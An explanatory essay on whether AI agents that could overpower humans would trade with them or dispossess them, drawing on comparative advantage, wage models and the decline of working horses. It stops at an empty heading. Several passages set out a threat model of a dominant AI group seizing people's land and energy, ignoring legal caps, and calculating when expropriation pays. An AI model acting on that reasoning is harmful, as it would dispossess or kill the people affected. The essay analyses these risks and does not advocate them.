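# Would AI agents that dominate humans trade with them or dispossess them?

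## What is the dispute, and what does comparative advantage prove?

Since the early nineteenth century, economists have taught that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply that lesson to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Such agents make plans, operate software and machines, buy and sell, and hand work to one another. These writers argue that even if AI agents came to out-produce people at every task, the agents would still do better by trading with people than by ignoring them.

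The dispute is about AI agents that can overpower people as well as out-produce them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still has to pay the secretary, partly because she cannot simply seize the secretary's property. Call a set of AI agents a *dominant group* if, acting together, they can take what others hold and bear the losses involved. The agents need not be copies of one system, and the losses need not be trivial. Whether a dominant group will ever exist is a separate question with a large literature. The question here is whether such a group, if one did exist and was also more productive than people, would gain more by trading with them or by taking the land, energy and matter they use.

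Matthew Barnett thinks AI agents would trade with humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects agents whose goals differ from people's to seek legal rights, get jobs and acquire property within existing institutions. He argues that the world is not zero-sum and that scale and specialisation would make people richer along with the agents. Part of his confidence comes from doubting that any single AI will be strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise, so he does not fully accept the premise that AI agents would dominate humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argues that AI systems far more capable than people, and indifferent to them, would gain more from using the resources people live on than from anything people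 could sell them.

### Three ways to lose

People could come off badly in such a world in three quite different ways, and debaters often slide from one to another.

Wages could fall too low to live on even if every property right stays in force and AI agents pay for whatever they use. Someone who owns nothing except the ability to work may find that no employer offers a *subsistence wage*, the pay that just covers what a person needs to stay alive. A neighbour who owns land or shares might do very well in the same economy.

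*Expropriation* is deliberately taking what another party holds without paying for it. The incentive to do it depends on how valuable the holdings are to the taker and the resources needed to seize them, and hardly on how well the victims work. A landowner can be unaffected by falling wages and still be the obvious target.

*Displacement* occurs when a party loses what it lives on as an unintended side effect of someone else's activity. If a group builds so many power stations along a river that the water becomes too warm for fish, it displaces the fishing villages downstream, even if it never considered them.

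The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A law against theft does not help someone whose labour has no buyers, and a tax-funded income does not help anyone if the dominant group ignores tax collectors. The distinction also explains some of the disagreement in the debate. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), discusses only wages and expressly sets aside the danger of AI killing everybody. A critic objected in the comments that comparative advantage does not meaningfully apply, since an AI could get better things by doing the work itself. The post's author replied that it applies in nearly every circumstance, and that human wages can go to zero anyway. The critic was asking whether an AI would buy from people at all, while the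 author was asking what people would earn if it did.

### Opportunity cost and a worked example

The *opportunity cost* of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. For a baker with one oven, the opportunity cost of baking a tray of rolls is the cake the oven could have baked instead. A party has a *comparative advantage* in a good when it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if it is worse at making everything.

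Yudkowsky explains the theorem with two invented countries before he attacks its use. Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hotdogs and hotdog buns. The last column below follows from his figures. Freedonia could make 22.5 buns in the 6 hours it takes to make ten hotdogs, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog.

| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Opportunity cost of one hotdog |
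|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 2.25 buns |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1.5 buns |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, for a total of 26. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hotdogs and 20 on buns, for a total of 50.

Now suppose Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hotdogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania stops making buns and makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. After the trade, each country has 30 buns and 30 hotdogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, so together they work 70 hours instead of the 76 they needed without trade.

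The last column of the table shows where the saving comes from. The countries trade at 2 buns per hotdog. Freedonia gives up 2 buns for each hotdog it buys, instead of the 2.25 it would give up to make one at home. Sylvania receives 2 buns for each hotdog it sells and gives up only 1.5 to make it. Any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 would leave both countries better off than they were alone.

If Freedonia's workers became a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hotdog, because the factor of a thousand cancels out of the ratio. One country can't have the lower opportunity cost in both goods, since giving up fewer buns for a hotdog means giving up more hotdogs for a bun. The countries would have nothing to gain from trade only if their ratios were exactly equal. The theorem attracts people who think about very capable AI because it depends only on these ratios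 and so holds however large the gap in ability is.

Freedonia's gain from trade shrinks as Freedonia gets faster. At a thousand times its old speed, it saves a thousandth of an hour of work on the whole transaction, or 3.6 seconds, while Sylvania still saves five hours.

The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1817. In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal still gains by importing English cloth, because the men who would have made cloth can get more of it by making wine and selling it. England trades the produce of 100 men for the produce of 80, but it also gains because making the wine itself would take 120.

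Ricardo's argument depends on capital not moving easily between countries, a condition that modern retellings tend to drop. He wrote that such an exchange could not happen between people in the same country, because capital moves easily from one province to another in search of profit. If English capital and labour could move to Portugal as freely as from London to Yorkshire, he noted, making both the cloth and the wine in Portugal would benefit English capitalists and consumers in both countries. He did not include English clothworkers who stayed behind among those who would gain. He thought capital stayed at home because its owners were reluctant to trust their property to a strange government and new laws.

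People and AI agents would probably work in one economy, with the same electricity, land and machinery available to whoever could use them best. That looks more like the relationship between London and Yorkshire than the one between England and Portugal.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Ricardo's condition is about capital, and four other conditions are about the traders. Textbooks seldom discuss these four at length because they hold so reliably between neighbouring countries at peace.

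Each party owns itself and its resources. The Sylvanians own their labour and their hotdogs, so Freedonia can get them only by offering something in return.

Each party can also refuse to trade and live on its own. Sylvania's gain is measured against the 50 hours it needs without trade. If the Sylvanians could not feed themselves alone, perhaps because someone else had fenced off the wheat fields, they could be better off than without trade and still be very badly off.

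The third assumption is that both parties go on existing whatever happens. This is the target of Yudkowsky's main objection, that the arithmetic takes everyone's continued labour for granted. The example leaves out the resources needed to keep a Sylvanian alive and the other uses Freedonia might have for Sylvania's land. The calculation can therefore compare trading with Sylvania to leaving it alone, but it cannot compare either option to replacing it. Yudkowsky illustrates the omission with working horses, whose labour was not always worth the hay they ate once there were cars.

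Finally, the gains from a trade have to exceed the money and time spent making it. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a later piece of fiction by Yudkowsky, a character points out that if one country were on Earth and the other on Mars, the rocket fuel would cost far more than any sausages they might exchange. Rotten sausages in the shipment would add to the cost, because someone would have to check them all. The character is explaining why a chess master cannot use help from a club player. The master would take longer to put a question about the position into words and wait for an answer than to work it out alone. Likewise, the thousandfold Freedonia would lose by trading if placing the order took ten seconds, because only 3.6 seconds of its labour are at stake.

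A common objection to the idea that AIs would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants, supposedly because humans are strong enough to take whatever they want. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this explanation is broadly wrong. She argues that ants could do many useful things for humans, but that nobody can explain the work to them or bargain with them. If she is right, the comparison gives pessimists less support than they suppose, because humans can talk and keep agreements. But her argument doesn't show that a much faster AI would find talking with humans worth its time.

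### When conquest is possible

Transaction costs reduce or eliminate the gains from trade, whereas power changes what happens to a party that refuses to trade.

An *outside option* is what a party gets if it makes no deal. In the hotdog example, Sylvania's outside option is to produce everything itself, which takes 50 hours of work, so it will reject any price below 1.5 buns per hotdog. This ability to refuse is its only protection in the model.

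*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, by the pseudonymous writer Sherrinford, reworks Ricardo's example without that protection. In this version, England is a dictatorship that has conquered Portugal and can order the Portuguese to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour, so each country would still specialise as the theorem recommends. But whether the Portuguese gained or lost would depend entirely on the dictator's preferences. Sherrinford writes that their outside option would be death, rather than the self-sufficiency of Ricardo's original model.

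The same change is easy to make in Yudkowsky's example. A Freedonia that has conquered Sylvania can demand 30 hotdogs a season as tribute and make only its own buns. This takes Freedonia 8 hours, compared with 25 if it trades and 26 if it makes everything itself, not counting the effort of conquering and garrisoning Sylvania. The Sylvanians work 30 hours for Freedonia and then another 50 to supply themselves, if Freedonia lets them keep what they make. Sylvania still has the same comparative advantage in hotdogs, but it now helps determine which good Freedonia demands as tribute.

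Sherrinford's post also corrects a claim of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky wrote that Ricardo's law does not imply that Europeans could grow richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. Sherrinford answers that Ricardo's model does imply this, but does not rule out that the Europeans would grow richer still by taking the land. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so the theorem never applied to them. The correction is fair, and Yudkowsky's conclusion is better supported with it than with his original wording.

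The post also argues that being able to do something AI agents want done may not keep people safe, as is commonly hoped. A conqueror that can force people to work can take both their labour and their land, while one that cannot may have no reason to keep them alive. Being useful does give the stronger party a motive to preserve the weaker one, but it does not oblige the stronger party to pay.

### What it proves and what it leaves open

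If its assumptions hold, the theorem of comparative advantage is correct and applies to AI agents of any ability. When two parties have different opportunity costs, specialisation yields more output from the same labour, and some range of prices leaves both better off than they would be alone.

Comparative advantage does not fix the price. If Sylvania gets 2.25 buns for a hotdog, it can meet its needs with about 43 hours of work, while Freedonia still needs its original 26. If Sylvania gets 1.5, Freedonia needs only 22 hours, while Sylvania still needs its original 50. Both prices are consistent with the theorem. As Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes, the principle shows that two agents benefit, but not how the benefit is divided between them. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage determines which tasks workers should do to maximise output, but not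 what they earn, which could be below subsistence.

A large total output also doesn't imply that anyone in particular holds much of it. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) illustrates this by changing the standard textbook model of a market. It replaces what each person owns at the start with a ranking by strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. The strongest agent takes the bundle of goods it likes best out of everything available, the next strongest takes its favourite from the remainder, and so on. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, the result is efficient in the same sense that economists prize in competitive markets: nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off.

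For example, if three agents share ten loaves, and the strongest wants six while the other two want three each, they end up with six, three and one. The weakest gets a loaf only because the other two are full. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their model needs this limit on appetite, since without it the strongest agent takes everything. They also leave out the resources spent on using force, just as the textbook model leaves out those spent on protecting property. The jungle model therefore doesn't predict what a dominant group would do. It does show that the promise of an efficient outcome shouldn't reassure the weaker party unless it knows how much the stronger party wants and what resources the stronger party would spend on taking it.

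The theorem's largest omission is that it doesn't compare trading with taking. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short post, illustrates this with invented numbers. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, which would have taken 20,000 joules to make at home. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make. Both gain, as the theorem predicts. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person used to make that one video, it could make 500 videos itself.

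According to the post, these figures imply that an AI facing a person who could make a hundred videos in the single day before the world ended would try to seize the person's energy even with a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success. This overstates the AI's incentive because it ignores the trade the AI would give up. A day's trade in a hundred videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, and the person's whole supply is 1,000,000, so the attempt becomes worthwhile at about one chance in a thousand. That correction gives the person little more protection. The result depends on the AI being short of energy, losing only the trade if the attempt fails, and losing nothing if it succeeds.

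Defenders of trade focus on those points. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay observed that the United States could easily invade and occupy Costa Rica, but that this doesn't make invading rational, because the benefits are presumably smaller than even the modest costs. On this view, a dominant group would face resistance from people, any laws and norms that forbid such seizures, and distrust from other AI agents who saw what it had done. Together these costs could be small and still exceed the value of what people hold. Others in the same thread replied that the cost of killing people would be close to zero for a sufficiently advanced AI, and that extra energy early on could be worth a great deal to it. Comparative advantage cannot settle this disagreement, because the theorem includes neither the value of what people hold nor the cost of seizing it.

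## Would human labour earn enough to live on?

Suppose that nobody steals and that most people still live by selling their work. Comparative advantage means they will have useful work to do, but whether it pays enough for food and rent depends on how much one more worker adds to output when AI agents can do every job.

### Barnett's wage model

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard textbook formula for an economy's output:

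Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y is total output and L is labour. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment that people can make more of. W is land, which stands here for anything essential that investment cannot increase. A is the level of technology, or how much the economy produces from given inputs. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land doubles output, just as adding a second identical Earth would.

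In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's *marginal product*, the output that one more worker adds. Differentiating the formula with respect to L gives:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace a person in any job, including physical ones. Such AI workers count towards L, so building many of them affects wages as a population boom would.

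AI workers could also build factories and roads, so capital (K) would probably grow too. If labour and capital both grow N-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by N^(−c). The table uses invented exponents (0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land) and shows everything relative to the starting point.

| | Output | Wage | Rent per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
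| 100 times the labour | 15.8 | 0.16 | 15.8 |
| 100 times the labour and capital | 63 | 0.63 | 63 |
| The same, with technology twice as good | 126 | 1.26 | 126 |

With these exponents, a shortage of capital lowers wages far more than a shortage of land. If technology is frozen and the wage starts at ten times subsistence, it falls to subsistence once labour grows about 316-fold with capital fixed, or ten-billion-fold with capital growing at the same rate as labour. Scarce land therefore lowers wages only weakly in the long run, unless land matters more than in this example. With a land exponent of 0.3 and capital still keeping pace with labour, about two thousand times as much labour would bring the wage down to subsistence.

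Pay looks worse when measured in land. The wage divided by the rent is (a/c) · (W/L), which includes neither technology nor capital. In each of the last three rows, an hour's pay rents a hundredth as much land as it did at the start, even in the row where wages have risen. Better technology can keep a landless worker fed only by producing more food per acre. Barnett imagines a similar case, in which so many AI workers compete for land that a person's wages no longer buy enough food.

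### The floor under wages

In an economy with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence recover because people die or have fewer surviving children, which makes labour scarcer. Barnett thinks this describes most of history before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept cancelling out slow improvements in farming.

AI workers don't need food, so their numbers can keep growing after wages fall below what a person needs to live on. Suppose a person needs $10 a day to stay alive, and an AI that does the same day's work costs $2 in electricity and replacement hardware. When a day's work sells for $10, anyone who adds another AI makes $8 a day. Investors keep adding them until a day's work sells for about $2. No employer will then pay a person more than $2 for it, and the wage won't rise when people leave the workforce, because more AIs will replace them.

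The argument holds only if running an AI costs less than keeping a person alive. Barnett thinks this will probably be true eventually, because people get tired, lose concentration and forget things. Even an AI on hardware no more energy-efficient than a brain would get more done with the same energy.

### Better technology and more capital

The usual reply is that wages have risen for two centuries while machines took over one job after another. In Barnett's formula, wages rose because technology (A) and capital (K) grew faster than the workforce. AI researchers could make technology improve faster still. If AI workers and capital both grow by 20% a year and the exponent on land is 0.1, technology has to improve by just under 2% a year to keep wages level. Barnett finds it plausible that technology will improve that fast for many years after AGI arrives.

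He is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks innovation must eventually run out. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think growth will end someday, but it is little help in predicting when, since the argument works equally well whether innovation runs out in fifty years or five thousand.

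The case for capital is strongest if land hardly matters. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling labour and capital doubles output, the highest attainable wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Workers' share of US national income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and the paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again while raising average wages. That estimate is for today's economy, where machines still need people, and it stops applying if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they use. Barnett thinks they might, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking.

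Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models this race between automation and capital. It divides all work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and people can do any task. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output.

As long as there are many tasks machines can't do, people concentrate on those and earn more than machines do, because human labour is scarce. Once few such tasks are left, there isn't enough of that work for everyone, so some people have to do the same work as machines, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. In one illustration, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, and stop falling before machines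 can do everything.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. With full automation in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse in this case too, but start recovering around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce relative to capital again.

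With the parameters that Korinek and Suh use, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and is 0.5 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two-thirds. In a rich country, that would mean hardship for most workers but not starvation. The wage falls further in an extended version of the model, which includes a resource in fixed supply. There it ends up equal to the cost of owning a machine that could do the job, which is 0.14 with the same parameters. Even in the slow, 1%-a-year future, wages peak after about ten years, and people lose their scarcity value after about 25. These levels depend on the assumption that one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

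### Scarce computing power

Some optimists accept that AI will be better than people at everything but still expect good wages, because AI runs on computing power, which is limited. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that society will use scarce computing power where it is worth most and leave the rest of the work to people.

In his example, an AI that uses a unit of computing power for an hour-long medical appointment produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. But the AI could produce $2,000 by using that unit for electrical engineering, $1,000 more than from the appointment, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

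Critics told Smith that he had failed to imagine how cheap computing would become. He replied that his argument would hold however much computing power there was. More computing power makes society richer, he said, and richer people want more of everything, so the value of computing power in its best use keeps rising. People in a society that rich might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment with a human doctor.

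He is right that computing power will always have an opportunity cost, but that cost can be low. In his example the AI's appointment is worth five of the human's, so the human's hour can't sell for more than about a fifth of the price of a unit of computing power. If the unit costs $2,000, that ceiling is $400, and the doctor can earn the full $200. If the unit costs $100, the ceiling is $20. Demand can push up the price of computing power only while suppliers can't build more. If they can keep building, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the chips and electricity.

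Smith himself wrote that if making more computing power takes only more energy, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. He hoped that other bottlenecks would prevent this, and pointed out that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stated explicitly that good wages require some limit on AI that does not also apply to people, such as a shortage of chips or a legal cap on the land and energy that data centres use. A dominant group could ignore a legal cap, so of these two limits only a chip shortage could still protect wages.

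Econlib offers a reason to expect a limit on how far the price of computing can fall. Transistors can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the atomic limit, a smaller improvement than the 280-fold drop in the cost of running a given level of AI between 2022 and 2024. But if the price of computing fell in step with density, the doctor's $400 ceiling would still fall to less than $3.

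In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo builds a full model around the same idea. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without *bottleneck work*, such as producing energy or moving goods. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, and he suggests that the arts and hospitality may be examples.

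AI ends up doing at least part of all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage in it. If only people did some essential job, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. That would eventually limit growth enough to make it worth using computing power for the job. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but its wages can't rise very high, because above a certain wage it would be worth automating too.

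A worker's pay therefore settles at or below the price of the computing power needed to replace them. Pay stays above zero but stops growing with the economy. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that computers could eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion people would then contribute at most about 10^28, a tiny share of the total, and nearly all income would go to whoever owns the computers.

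Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers set up a zone without AI and produced exactly as people used to, they would earn the old wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise output, so those workers must already be producing and earning at least as much where they are. The proof covers only total wages, and particular workers could still lose a great deal. Restrepo expects sudden pay cuts if automation arrives as a series of technical breakthroughs, and a smoother adjustment if a shortage of computing power slows it down.

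The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI needs land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks AI would help to expand the supply of both. Seth Benzell discusses the chapter with Fradkin in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast, and finds this part naive. He says the argument relies on there always being a forest where people can go and cut wood, and that a very powerful AI might want the wood first.

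### The argument over Krier's tool

Much of this came up in a public disagreement about a small web tool that Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built to illustrate comparative advantage. The tool divides work between ten people and ten AIs to maximise total output, which leaves the people with jobs such as making furniture or giving therapy.

Simon Lermen, who thinks comparative advantage is the wrong way to think about AI risk, objected that the number of AIs would not stay at ten, since companies can keep adding more. He also pointed out that people need food and space however little they produce, and that an AI has no use for furniture or therapy. Krier had already said, in a reply under his announcement, that comparative advantage would not be enough for people to flourish. Lermen admitted to caricaturing the position somewhat.

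The theorem still holds when more AIs are added, contrary to what Lermen supposed. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger, it still makes both goods, and its own costs set the price. In the hotdog example, a giant Freedonia would give Sylvania 2.25 buns per hotdog, the best rate Sylvania could get. Lermen's point about food and space is a stronger objection, because Krier's tool shows who should do which task but not what anyone is paid. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, which grew out of a later discussion with Krier, introduces a different tool that lets users vary what AI can do and how quickly employers adopt it.

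### How likely is it?

In January 2025, Barnett guessed that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The 20-year figure took into account laws protecting human workers, distrust of AI managers and customers who prefer to deal with people. That October, in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expected full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but gave no new probability.

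Benzell and Andrey Fradkin are more hopeful. Benzell gave a 70% chance that average real wages worldwide will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71% after discussing Restrepo's chapter. Fradkin said about 80% during the conversation, although the episode's written summary describes him as agnostic. Wages could fall far below today's average and still cover food, so both presumably think pay below subsistence is less likely than Barnett did.

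Larger surveys have asked about employment more than pay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the views of 69 economists, among others, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that AI would progress very rapidly and by 2030 be able to run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Their median forecast for that case was that 55% of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. That is a large drop, but so many people would be unlikely to stay in the labour force if wages were too low to live on. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the AI developer Anthropic, covers only the period to 2030. In its scenarios, pay for cognitive work grows more slowly than it would without AI, and pay for other work grows faster.

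None of these forecasts assumes a dominant group. They mostly concern the next few decades or an economy that people still run, so they provide little evidence about the end state in Barnett's model.

### Living on something other than wages

The more people depend on wages, the more falling wages hurt them. Suppose someone earns 90 from work and 10 from renting out land. In the third row of the table, where labour and capital have both grown a hundredfold, their pay falls to 57 but their rent rises to 631. A neighbour who earned 100 from work alone now earns 63. If capital hasn't kept up with labour, the landowner's total income is about 173 and the neighbour's is 16.

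Barnett and colleagues expect most people to be in the landowner's position. Many families own a house or a pension, and for a century rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They think people who own almost nothing could live badly or even starve, but they consider this danger small for citizens of rich democracies. All three work at Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

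The comparison with Qatar leaves out who holds power there. Qatari citizens control the police, the courts and the oil and gas, and the migrants who do most of the work can't take that control from them. A workforce of dominant AI agents could take it from humans. Restrepo's argument also assumes secure ownership. He argues that even if land became the bottleneck, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people would be better off because they own the land. Barnett wrote in January 2025 that people might eventually lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution, and might then be unable to live on what they could earn.

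## Does the fate of working horses show what would happen to people?

Working horses are the usual example of labour that became worth less than it cost to maintain. Americans bought more and more of them during a century of new machinery, then almost stopped using them within about forty years. Writers who worry about AI ask why human workers should expect to fare better.

The comparison is older than modern AI. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief used horses to show how productivity statistics can mislead. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per horse rose because fewer horses remained, so horses seemed more productive even as they became less cost-effective. By 1982 he was arguing that computers were taking over white-collar work and that human labour might stop being the main factor of production (quoted in Conversable Economist's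 *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

Leontief set out the full comparison between workers and horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that workers who lose their jobs in one industry will not necessarily find work in another, just as horses did not. Lower wages could delay their replacement by machines, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. But the delay would have been temporary, because tractors could keep improving and there is a limit to how little a horse can eat.

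He did not think people had to end up like the horses, because people can vote. He wrote that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture. He proposed shorter working hours and income transfers, and assumed the government would answer to the people losing their jobs.

Yudkowsky drops that assumption and reaches a much harsher conclusion. He focuses less on the horse's job than on its hay, which he compares to the sunlight people live on. The historian Matthew Lowenstein develops the same idea in *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, a paper for the Hoover Institution. People were fond of horses, he says, but not fond enough to keep growing feed for millions of animals they no longer needed. He expects AI agents with their own goals to face the same incentive over the resources people need.

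### Counting the horses

Published figures for the peak differ by a few million, mostly because they cover different animals. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001) count farm animals and separate out those old enough to work. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, also covers only farms. The economist Brian Albrecht, who thinks the comparison with people fails, gives national totals in *You are not a horse* (2026), a post in his newsletter Economic Forces.

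| Year | Number | Animals counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | US horse population | Albrecht |
| 1918 | 26.7 million (peak) | Horses and mules on farms, all ages | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 1920 | almost 26 million | Horses and mules on farms | Csorba |
| 1920 | 27.3 million | US horse population | Albrecht |
| 1923 | 20.7 million (peak) | Farm horses and mules aged three and over | Olmstead and Rhode |
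| 1958 | 3.3 million | Horses and mules on farms | Csorba |
| 1960 | just under 3 million | Farm draft animals | Olmstead and Rhode |

About 2.1 million more horses and mules lived off farms in 1920, pulling carts in cities and wagons in mines. Adding them to Csorba's figure gives about 28 million, so Albrecht's 27.3 million probably includes them. With off-farm animals included, the 1918 peak was roughly 29 million. The off-farm population was already shrinking by then, so the national total may have peaked a year or two earlier.

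The decline started slowly. Csorba's figures imply that numbers fell by about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958.

### Why numbers rose before they collapsed

Railways increased the demand for horses, even though a train could replace every coach and wagon along its route. Lowenstein explains that railways increased the volume of goods and passengers so much that the extra short trips to and from stations needed more horses than the long trips had. Some people at the time predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete. Machines could eventually do that, but several decades later than these people expected.

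Early farm engines left plenty for horses to do too. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, report that the first petrol tractors weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and that American farmers had only about 1,000 of them in 1910. These tractors could plough hard, dry ground and drive a threshing machine, but they were useless for weeding between rows of growing corn. Manufacturers then removed these limitations one at a time. Ford's small Fordson arrived in 1917, and the Farmall, which could work among growing crops, followed in the mid-1920s. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors good at hauling, one of the horse's remaining jobs.

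Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors accounted for 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. Total pulling power grew more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960. So demand for pulling power grew as it got cheaper, but the amount horses supplied fell by about 85%.

The number of farms with horses was slow to reflect the shift to tractors. In 1940, when tractors already supplied most of the power, 72% of farms still kept a horse or mule, and only about 5% had a tractor but no horse or mule. By 1956, according to Csorba, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

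### The land that fed them

A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that at the peak in 1915, American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, 79 million for animals on farms and 14 million for those elsewhere. That was more than a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Farm horses and mules also grazed roughly 80 million acres of pasture.

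By 1960 the cropland figure was 5 million acres. Farmers switched most of the land to food and fibre for people, and used the pasture mainly for dairy cows and beef cattle. They also planted new crops. Steckel and White find that farmers grew 18 million acres of soybeans and 16 million of grain sorghum in 1954, and much less corn and cotton than before. The total area of field crops was only 6% higher than in 1909.

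The analogy is strongest here because the land that fed the horses could be used for something else. Suppose a horse does $150 worth of work a year (the figures are invented) and eats the produce of three acres that would earn $30 an acre under wheat. The farmer gives up $90 to keep the horse and gains $60 overall. If a tractor can then do the same work for $70, the horse's work is worth only $70, even though the horse is as strong as before. That is less than the $90 the land would earn, so the farmer does better to pay for the tractor and grow wheat. The horse may still have a comparative advantage in some task, but keeping it makes sense only if its work there is worth at least $90 a year.

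Cheaper feed can delay the switch to tractors, much as Leontief said. If so many farmers give up horses that the land earns only $15 an acre, feeding the horse costs $45, and the farmer keeps it until the tractor's price falls further. Something like this seems to have happened. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the spread of tractors changed the prices of horses and feed, which helps explain why earlier studies found so little difference in cost between horses and tractors and why farmers used both for decades.

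Horses also took labor to look after. By 1944 tractors were saving American farmers about 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with the years around 1920, and 760 million of those hours had been spent looking after animals. People might similarly take up an AI agent's time if it had to explain tasks to them and check the results. Olmstead and Rhode think the land no longer needed for feed almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices and added to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s. Farmers had reason to replace horses even if the other use of the land wasn't very valuable, as long as it was worth more than the work the horses could still do.

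### How people differ from horses

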